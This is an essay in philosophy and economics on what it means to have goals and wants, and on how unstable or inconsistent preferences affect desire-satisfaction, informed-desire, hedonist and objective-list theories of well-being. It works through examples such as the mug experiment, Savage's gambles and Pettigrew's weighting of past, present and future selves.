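Watson proposed instead that an agent's own aims come from what she judges to be worth doing. He imagined a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees no value in doing it, so the urge isn't one of his own aims. On this view, Joan's reflective desires often matter more because they usually express her judgment of what is good. But Watson later conceded that people can fully embrace an action they don't think is best. Joan might eat three cookies on her birthday, know it was unwise, and not wish she had done otherwise.

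### Two buttons

Alexander based a test on a similar idea, but his doesn't require counting levels of desire. He imagined one button that delivers an outcome without the usual act and another that removes the urge or goal. He also asked how someone would feel about a missed chance. His examples, an urge to eat a cookie while dieting and a boy's ambition to be an astronaut, apply directly to Joan.

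| | Cookie | Becoming an astronaut |
|---|---|---|
| A button delivers it: a cookie in her stomach, or a job as an astronaut | She feels no urge to press | She presses |
| A button removes the urge or ambition | She presses | She refuses, because she would then never become an astronaut |
| A distraction makes her miss the chance | She doesn't mind | She is angry later |

Alexander concluded that the cookie urge is a tendency and not a preference, because nothing in him is trying to bring about a world in which he has eaten cookies. He thought the goals people endorse behave to some degree like genuine preferences, though they often have little influence on daily life. For example, many people believe that helping others is the most important thing there is, yet give away much less than half their income. He also rejected the idea of a fair compromise between conscious and unconscious wishes,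 because he thought the unconscious, like a tornado, will not keep a deal.

The button that puts a cookie straight into one's stomach is a poor test of whether the urge to eat a cookie has a goal, because it leaves out the taste. The urge isn't a desire to have a cookie in one's stomach, but it could still be a desire to taste one. Similarly, a hill walker may refuse a button that would put her on the summit and still have a goal in walking.

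The removal button tests whether Joan would protect the goal, but she can want something without protecting her desire for it. After nine rejections, she might be glad to lose her ambition to go into space, and it would be strange to infer that she had never wanted to go. Her answer also depends on when someone asks her. If she is already holding the cookie, she might prefer to keep her appetite until she has finished eating.

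Alexander's readers defended unconscious wants in other ways. One pointed out that unconscious processes select the thoughts that become conscious, so the two can't be separate agents. The reader also argued that conscious principles are often guesses about unconscious reactions. For example, someone might adopt an ethical theory, then give it up after finding that it has a horrifying implication. Their unconscious reaction seems a better guide to what they value than the theory was.

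Another reader asked why addicts find it so hard to check into rehab if their craving isn't a preference. The craving seems to protect itself, as a goal would. Someone replied that the reluctance can be explained by rehab being unpleasant and embarrassing, with benefits that are a long way off. Hyperbolic discounting would predict the same thing. Someone also suggested that how much a person endorses a desire depends on the circumstances. A desire to waste an evening on an entertaining website is unwelcome the night before a job interview but welcome the night after. Joan's taste for cookies may bother her only because she is on a diet.

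These replies show that an urge doesn't stop being a want just because the person rejects it. Alexander's test is more useful for identifying which wants someone would defend than for determining whether she has any.

### Goals one commits to

Joan could spend twenty years endorsing the goal of becoming an astronaut and never apply. In work that began in the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions differ from desires because they settle what to do. Once Joan intends to apply next spring, she stops asking herself whether to apply and works out whom to ask for references. She also rules out a holiday that would clash with the interviews. She can want both without being irrational, but she can't rationally plan on both if she knows they clash. Consistency is therefore a reasonable demand on her plans, which are far fewer than her wants.

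A plan can also give someone a goal that doesn't come from how they rank their options. If two flying schools are equally good, Joan has no preference between them. When she enrols at one, getting there on Saturday mornings becomes her goal. Bratman thinks it can be right to stick to a plan despite temptation. Roughly, Joan should do so if she would later be glad that she had and would regret giving in. But he doesn't think that deciding to do something makes it worth doing, because then Joan could give herself a good reason to live on cookies just by deciding to.

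Christine Korsgaard gives commitment a larger role, arguing that people make themselves into unified agents through the way they choose, a process she calls *self-constitution*. She rejects the idea that a person's action is determined by whichever is stronger, reason or desire, because the action then wouldn't be the person's own. Following Plato, she compares a person to a city, which can act as a whole only if it has a constitution that determines whose decisions count as the city's.

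Korsgaard uses a student called Jeremy to illustrate what happens without such unity. He sits down to study but feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a shop to look for a book he saw in the window, but before he finds it he meets a friend and goes with him to a bar. The noise there gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a drink, and his head hurts too much to study. Jeremy hasn't done any of the things he set out to do. This is a good argument for commitment, but at each point he did want something, and he acted on it. So the example shows only that someone without a settled constitution is unlikely to achieve his goals, not that he has none.

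Korsgaard argues that Joan can make herself into a unified agent without already being one, because living things are always making themselves into what they are. A giraffe stays a giraffe by eating leaves and digesting them, and no finished giraffe has to exist before that activity starts. The comparison explains how an agent could maintain its unity, but it is less clear that it explains how Joan chooses one constitution over another.

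A still stronger commitment is a *life goal* in a strict sense, which is something a person wants for its own sake, protects from change, and looks for better ways to pursue in every part of her life. A doctor who works hard to save lives in her hospital but never considers saving any elsewhere has only a career plan. Joan's ambition would be a life goal if she chose her degree, her exercise and her home with it in mind, and tried to stay the kind of person who would go. Life goals need not be outcomes. Achilles seems to have wanted to live as the bravest warrior would. If he had only wanted to be famous for his courage, he would have thought harder about which battles he was likely to survive.

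A mouse has no life goals in this sense, and probably no plans of Bratman's kind. Newall and Peacey report that a few animals in Ainslie's experiments learned to restrict their own future choices by committing to the larger reward in advance. But they may have learned this because it got them the larger reward, without any idea of a plan. Ainslie says that only humans need to protect long-term plans.

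Other mammals can still have goals on these views. Bratman treats planning as an addition to a simpler capacity to act for a purpose, and an animal can have that capacity without planning. Korsgaard says that animals act, and that instinct does for them roughly what principles do for people. Frankfurt's wantons also have desires. If having a goal required commitment, neither a rat that stops pressing a lever once it dislikes the pellets nor a baby reaching for a bottle would have one. Commitment more plausibly explains which goals a person can hold herself to.

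### Being wrong about one's own goals

Suppose Joan says, "I want to be an astronaut, and I don't really want cookies." If Churchland is right, nobody wants anything, so Joan is wrong about space and right about cookies. He would count any sincere report of a desire as mistaken, so on his view we can't distinguish Joan from someone who only pretends to be interested in space. With a later theory of the brain, we might be able to distinguish them in other terms.

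On Ainslie's view, Joan is wrong about the cookies, because an interest in them wins every Friday. Her most harmful mistake is assuming on Monday that her current preference will last, because it leads her to do nothing to prepare for Friday.

If Joan's goals are what she endorses, she may be right that she wants to avoid cookies even as she eats one. She would be wrong that she wants to go to space if she endorsed only being someone who aims high, and would be content for everyone to believe she had applied. This is an easy mistake, because fear of disappointing people and a wish for admiration can both feel like wanting to go.

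An agent can also endorse a goal without the endorsement ever affecting what it does, and such an endorsement is weak evidence of what the agent wants. Alexander imagines that his robot's intelligent module watches the laser fire, concludes that it is on a holy quest against blue, and feels ashamed when the new lens makes it shoot yellow things. The module may well endorse the quest, but it mistakenly thinks that what it endorses controls the laser. A reader imagined a robot that says it would like a wiser version of itself to decide what it wants, and then goes straight back to firing at blue.

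On the view that commitment determines her goals, Joan is wrong to say that she has the goal of going to space if she has never settled the matter. She might reopen the question every spring, or keep putting off the application. But she can also acquire the goal partly by saying that she has it, if she says it to herself as a resolution and then keeps to it.

Joan could be right about her goals by all of these standards and still want to be an astronaut only because she thinks astronauts spend most of their careers in space. She would be wrong about the job, and she wouldn't learn that from a correct description of her goals.

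## Corrected preferences, well-being and reasons

If Joan becomes an astronaut, as she wanted, but spends most of her career in classrooms and simulators, her life may be no better for it. Her case is a problem for *desire-satisfaction theories* of well-being, which hold that a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she wants. Humean theories of reasons similarly hold that what a person has reason to do depends on her desires. If people want nothing, the simplest theories of both kinds imply that no life goes well or badly and that nobody has a reason to do anything. If people's wants shift or conflict, the theories may give two answers to the same question.

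### A mug or five dollars

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students whether they would rather have a coffee mug or various sums of money. They gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that both groups faced the same choice, since every student would leave with either a mug or money. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

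Suppose Priya is typical of both groups, and the sum on offer is $5. If the experimenter asks her to choose, she prefers the money, but if he hands her the mug first, she prefers the mug. A simple desire theory implies that the money is better for her in the first case and the mug in the second, and a simple Humean theory implies the same about what she has most reason to take. A Humean could say that her reasons changed when her desires did. It is harder to accept that what is better for her changed too, because the mug would be just as useful to her in either case.

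### What one would want with full information

Desire theorists had other grounds for correcting people's wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a drug that the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined. It gives no pleasure, but anyone who takes it wakes every morning with a strong desire for more, which they can satisfy easily and for free. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, people should start taking the drug.

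One repair gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as a desire not to be an addict. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) mentions another that gives priority to desires about desires. But a man who has lived in a monastery since childhood may want above all to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a gardener would be like.

The usual fix is therefore to ask what he would want if he knew. More information often seems to improve a desire. In an example from Loeb (1995), someone in a courtroom wants to see a man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence lawyer and not the accused. The philosopher Peter Railton built a theory of well-being on this idea. As Rosati (1995) quotes it, a person's good is what he would want himself to want or pursue if he had full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made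 no errors in reasoning.

We can picture this better-informed Joan as an adviser and ask what she would want the actual Joan to do, rather than what she would want for herself. She would want the actual Joan to spend a day at a training centre, though she would gain nothing from going herself because she already knows everything about astronauts' work.

On Michael Smith's related account, people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. A fully rational version of Watson's losing squash player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the actual player might hit his opponent if he went that close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court. Unlike Hume, Smith claims that all fully rational people would agree on what to want in given circumstances. Bernard Williams asked for a smaller correction. In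 his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that he doesn't know contains petrol. Williams denied that the man has a reason to drink it, but thought that people's reasons depend on what they already care about.

Full information doesn't remove every odd result of desire theories. In a case John Rawls made famous, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options wants most of all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. A desire theorist must either say that counting grass is the best life for her or find a fault in the desire other than ignorance.

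### Why correct wants at all

The philosopher David Enoch argued that desire theorists have no good reason to correct anyone's wants. People put new batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be right, and the batteries wouldn't matter. If a person's wants determine what is good for her, it is likewise hard to see what standard they could be corrected against. In *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, Philips similarly thinks we distrust preferences based on false beliefs because they are likely to miss what is good for us, which suggests that some things are good for us whether or not we prefer them.

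In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers Enoch with the example of an ice cream tasting. The organisers may ask people to clean their palates between flavours just so that each person knows what each flavour is really like, without having any view about which one people ought to like. Joan wants a job that consists mostly of spaceflight, and no such job exists. In a sense, then, she doesn't want the actual job, and a theory based on wants provides its own reason to discount her ambition.

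This is a good answer to Enoch, but it covers only mistakes about what an option is like. Priya has used plenty of mugs and knows what $5 will buy, so more information about either wouldn't help her decide which of her two preferences to discard.

Philosophers also disagree about whether correcting someone's desires can add new ones. Sobel thinks that someone who would love pineapple if she tried it may benefit from eating it even if she doesn't want it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that giving her the pineapple satisfies no desire she has, so a theory on which she benefits is really a theory of objective goods that uses hypothetical desires as evidence.

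### Advisers who disagree

Joan's adviser has to know what each of Joan's possible lives would be like, including as an astronaut, a nun and a mother of five. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this requirement is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of the debate by the blogger gwern, describes two ways the adviser might learn about the lives by living them.

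If she lived the lives in turn and remembered them all, her memories would change what the later ones were like. Sobel's example is first kisses. Joan could have had her first kiss with any of several people, but nobody can compare these kisses by experiencing each one, because only the first would be a first kiss.

Alternatively, the adviser might forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience each one as Joan would, but her ranking of the lives might depend on which one she was living. For example, she might rank the convent first as a nun but last as an astronaut. Someone would still have to decide how to combine these rankings.

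Connie Rosati doubted that one person could fully appreciate very different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, contrasts appreciating such lives with comparing liquorice and peach ice cream, which anyone can taste without becoming a different person. But a life of close attention to other people's feelings and a life of happily ignoring them require different characters. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

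Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. Suppose Greta freely points out her friends' faults and has no idea how much this hurts them. Her adviser has to understand the hurt, which takes empathy that Greta lacks. The adviser may then want Greta to be kinder, but Greta doesn't care what a more empathetic version of herself would want. If what is good for Greta has to connect with what she cares about, the adviser may have changed too much to speak for her.

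Norlin replies that these arguments work only against theories that require *full* information. A theory could instead require only as much information as the person can take in, and Murphy (1999) also suggests that a more modest requirement might escape the objections. Gwern's survey rejects Sobel's assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake, since any way of judging lives could sometimes be mistaken. One of its readers adds that two lives may be incomparable if well-informed versions of a person disagree about which to recommend. This would be a gap like Clara's between the egg and the album.

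On authority, Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates her. If Greta wants to be a good friend, her adviser is telling her how to be one. The reply is weaker if Greta has no such ideal. Sobel points out that people often welcome advice from someone who knows more, such as a local's advice on restaurants, but a diner who asks already wants a good dinner.

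These replies make corrected wants more credible, but corrected wants may then not give a complete ranking of lives. For example, Joan's adviser could tell her that she is wrong about astronauts, but not whether she should become a nun.

### The inner rational agent

Economists have had a similar debate about public policy. In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". They explain this as what people would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach *preference purification*.

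Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats each person as an *inner rational agent* trapped in a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how hunger or a prominent display affects a choice, but nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that Kahneman calls System 2. Infante and colleagues reply that reflection probably evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce consistent preferences by itself.

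"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the cafeteria display. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information there is. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit would make him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth. If they don't, SuperReasoner makes no mistake by taking whatever is at the front, and removing Joe's errors wouldn't reveal what Joe really prefers.

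The statistician Leonard Savage described how he corrected his own preferences between four gambles. He imagined a draw from 100 tickets.

| Tickets | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Savage had preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, which violated his own theory of rational choice. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so he decided to ignore them. Both choices were then between a guaranteed $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the guaranteed sum, and concluded that he had been wrong to prefer gamble 4.

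Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what Savage did, but doubt he found the one correct answer. Someone else might have preferred the ten chances in eleven and concluded that his mistake was in gamble 1. Reflection gave Savage consistent preferences, but he may not have had them before.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When households on a complicated energy tariff pay more than a rival would charge for the same supply, we can safely assume they would rather pay less. But we have no comparable fact to settle whether Priya overvalues the mug when she sells it or undervalues it when she chooses.

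The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification as a way to measure welfare, published a comment on Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's paper. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* gives a different answer by distinguishing procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together). It argues that economists can explain purified preferences in structural terms without supposing that anyone has a perfect reasoner inside them. This deals with the psychological objection. But Priya could make her attitudes to the mug fit together by settling on $3, $7 or something in between, so structural rationality alone may not determine which preference economists should attribute to her.

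Economists could also accept a partial answer. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant conditions change. Priya takes the mug over $2, and $10 over the mug, no matter how the experimenter asks. Between about $3 and $7, her choice depends on how the experimenter asks, so it doesn't establish which she prefers. Bernheim and Rangel hoped to narrow such gaps by discarding choices that people made when they couldn't pay attention or think properly, but neither of Priya's answers seems to be a choice of this kind.

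Someone who has to decide for another person may need a complete ranking anyway. Suppose a doctor is treating an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor adjust the answers until they fit a standard model, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred. They compare this to a study of unemployment in which an economist must assign a single home to each person who has two.

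Robert Sugden's alternative is to value people's opportunities instead of the satisfaction of their preferences. By this standard, it is good that Priya can have either the mug or the $5, and economists needn't work out which she prefers. Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's later book, asks how economists can still avoid paternalism when people's choices don't fit a single set of preferences. Sugden's proposal is an attractive answer to that question, but it doesn't help Priya decide, and it doesn't help the doctor. It also fits badly with Joan's request that her colleague keep the cookies away from her desk, since she was asking for fewer opportunities. It isn't much use to a dog's owner either, because a dog with free access to the kitchen may poison itself by eating chocolate.

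### Lives that change what one wants

Priya's preference changes with a question, but some choices change what a person wants for decades. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that having a first child can be such a choice. A woman can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. Paul compares the choice to an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it, but they now judge as vampires. She suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

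Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who could take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist also imagines a man who will wish he were single if he marries and wish he were married if he doesn't. Knowing this might settle whether he should marry if he wants to be married only on condition that he will still want it. But not all wants are conditional in this way. A man may want to be honest in twenty years even if he no longer cares about honesty by then.

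Bykvist shows that two natural ideas about preference and well-being can contradict each other. Suppose a man can live in a city or on an island, and these numbers show how he would feel about each life. A positive number means he favours that life, a negative number means he is against it, and zero means he is neutral.

| | His attitude to city life | His attitude to island life |
|---|---|---|
| If he lives in the city | 0 | −2 |
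| If he lives on the island | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a man prefers life in the city to life on an island, wherever he lives. The city then seems better for him. But he is neutral about his life when he lives in the city, and favours it when he lives on the island. If a life is good for someone when he favours it while living it, only the island life is good for him. Bykvist keeps this view and concludes that how someone would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant to how good that life would be for him.

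Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), instead proposes a weighted average of how much a person's past, present and future selves value each option. Suppose Elif plays the fiddle for a living and could retrain as a teacher. Each option gets a score out of 10 from her past self, her present self and the future self she would become if she took it.

| Self | Fiddling | Teaching |
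|---|---|---|
| Past | 9 | 2 |
| Present | 6 | 5 |
| Future | 7 | 9 |

With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, fiddling scores 6.9 and teaching 5.6. If Elif ignores her past self and gives 0.4 to the present and 0.6 to the future, fiddling scores 6.6 and teaching 7.4. So her choice can depend on the weights, and her selves may disagree about those too. Pettigrew thinks past selves can deserve some weight, for example if they made sacrifices for later ones. The method also needs all the scores to be on one scale. If the teacher she would become scores everything higher, that teacher's 9 may mean no more than the fiddler's 7.

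Pettigrew's method allows wants to change over time but requires each self to have fairly definite preferences, so it can help Elif more than Priya.

### Doing without stable wants

*Hedonism* is the view that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, Priya should take the mug or the money, whichever will give her more pleasure, and the experimenter's wording matters only if it affects how much pleasure she gets. Infante and colleagues note that people's reports of their happiness also shift with whatever they are thinking about. This makes happiness hard to measure, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about how someone feels.

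The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could convince Joan that she was walking on the moon while she lay in a laboratory. Many people think she would be missing something, but a hedonist has to say that her life would be going very well. A simple hedonist must also accept that an oyster with a faint, constant pleasure would have a better life than any human if it lived long enough. Eating hamburgers and reading Shakespeare don't seem to share any one feeling, so some philosophers define pleasure as experience that one wants to continue. If they are right, hedonism still depends on wants, though only on wants about what one is experiencing now.

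Hedonism applies to other mammals if they can feel. A rat with an infected tooth is badly off if it is in pain, whether or not it has consistent preferences. Its pain could also give people a reason to treat it, if not all reasons depend on what people already want.

*Objective list theories* hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These theories can explain what is missing from life in the machine, where Joan has no real friends and is wrong about almost everything. Critics call them elitist because they imply that a man could be better off for knowledge that bores him. One compromise is that knowledge benefits him only if he enjoys or wants it. This makes well-being depend partly on wants again, but it doesn't require a ranking.

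Someone also has to decide what goes on the list, and different animals may need different lists. Philips observes that what is good for sharks isn't necessarily good for ants. If building a nest before giving birth is good for a sow because it is part of her nature, she would be worse off in a bare crate even if she felt no frustration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think one theory of well-being covers every creature whose life can go well or badly, but some, including Korsgaard, have argued for separate theories for humans and other animals.

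A desire theorist can still base well-being on wants without requiring them to be stable, by counting each want when it occurs and asking whether the person gets what she wants at that time. This fits Bykvist's conclusion that what matters is how people feel about the life they are leading. But Parfit's drug is again a problem, since every morning it creates a want and satisfies it. The theorist also has to ignore Joan's wish to go to space until she goes, or find some other way to count wants about the future. Philips compares a gardener who has few wants and satisfies most of them with a city professional who satisfies many more but also has many more frustrated. We can't tell which life is better by counting wants unless we first decide how much a frustrated want subtracts.

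This last approach may suit other mammals better than it suits people, because other mammals probably have fewer wants about the distant future. The rats in the salt experiment could, without contradiction, benefit from salt on the day they were short of it and not on the day before. But an observer would have to distinguish wants from habits, because the rats that kept pressing a lever for saccharin they now disliked would have gained little from getting it.
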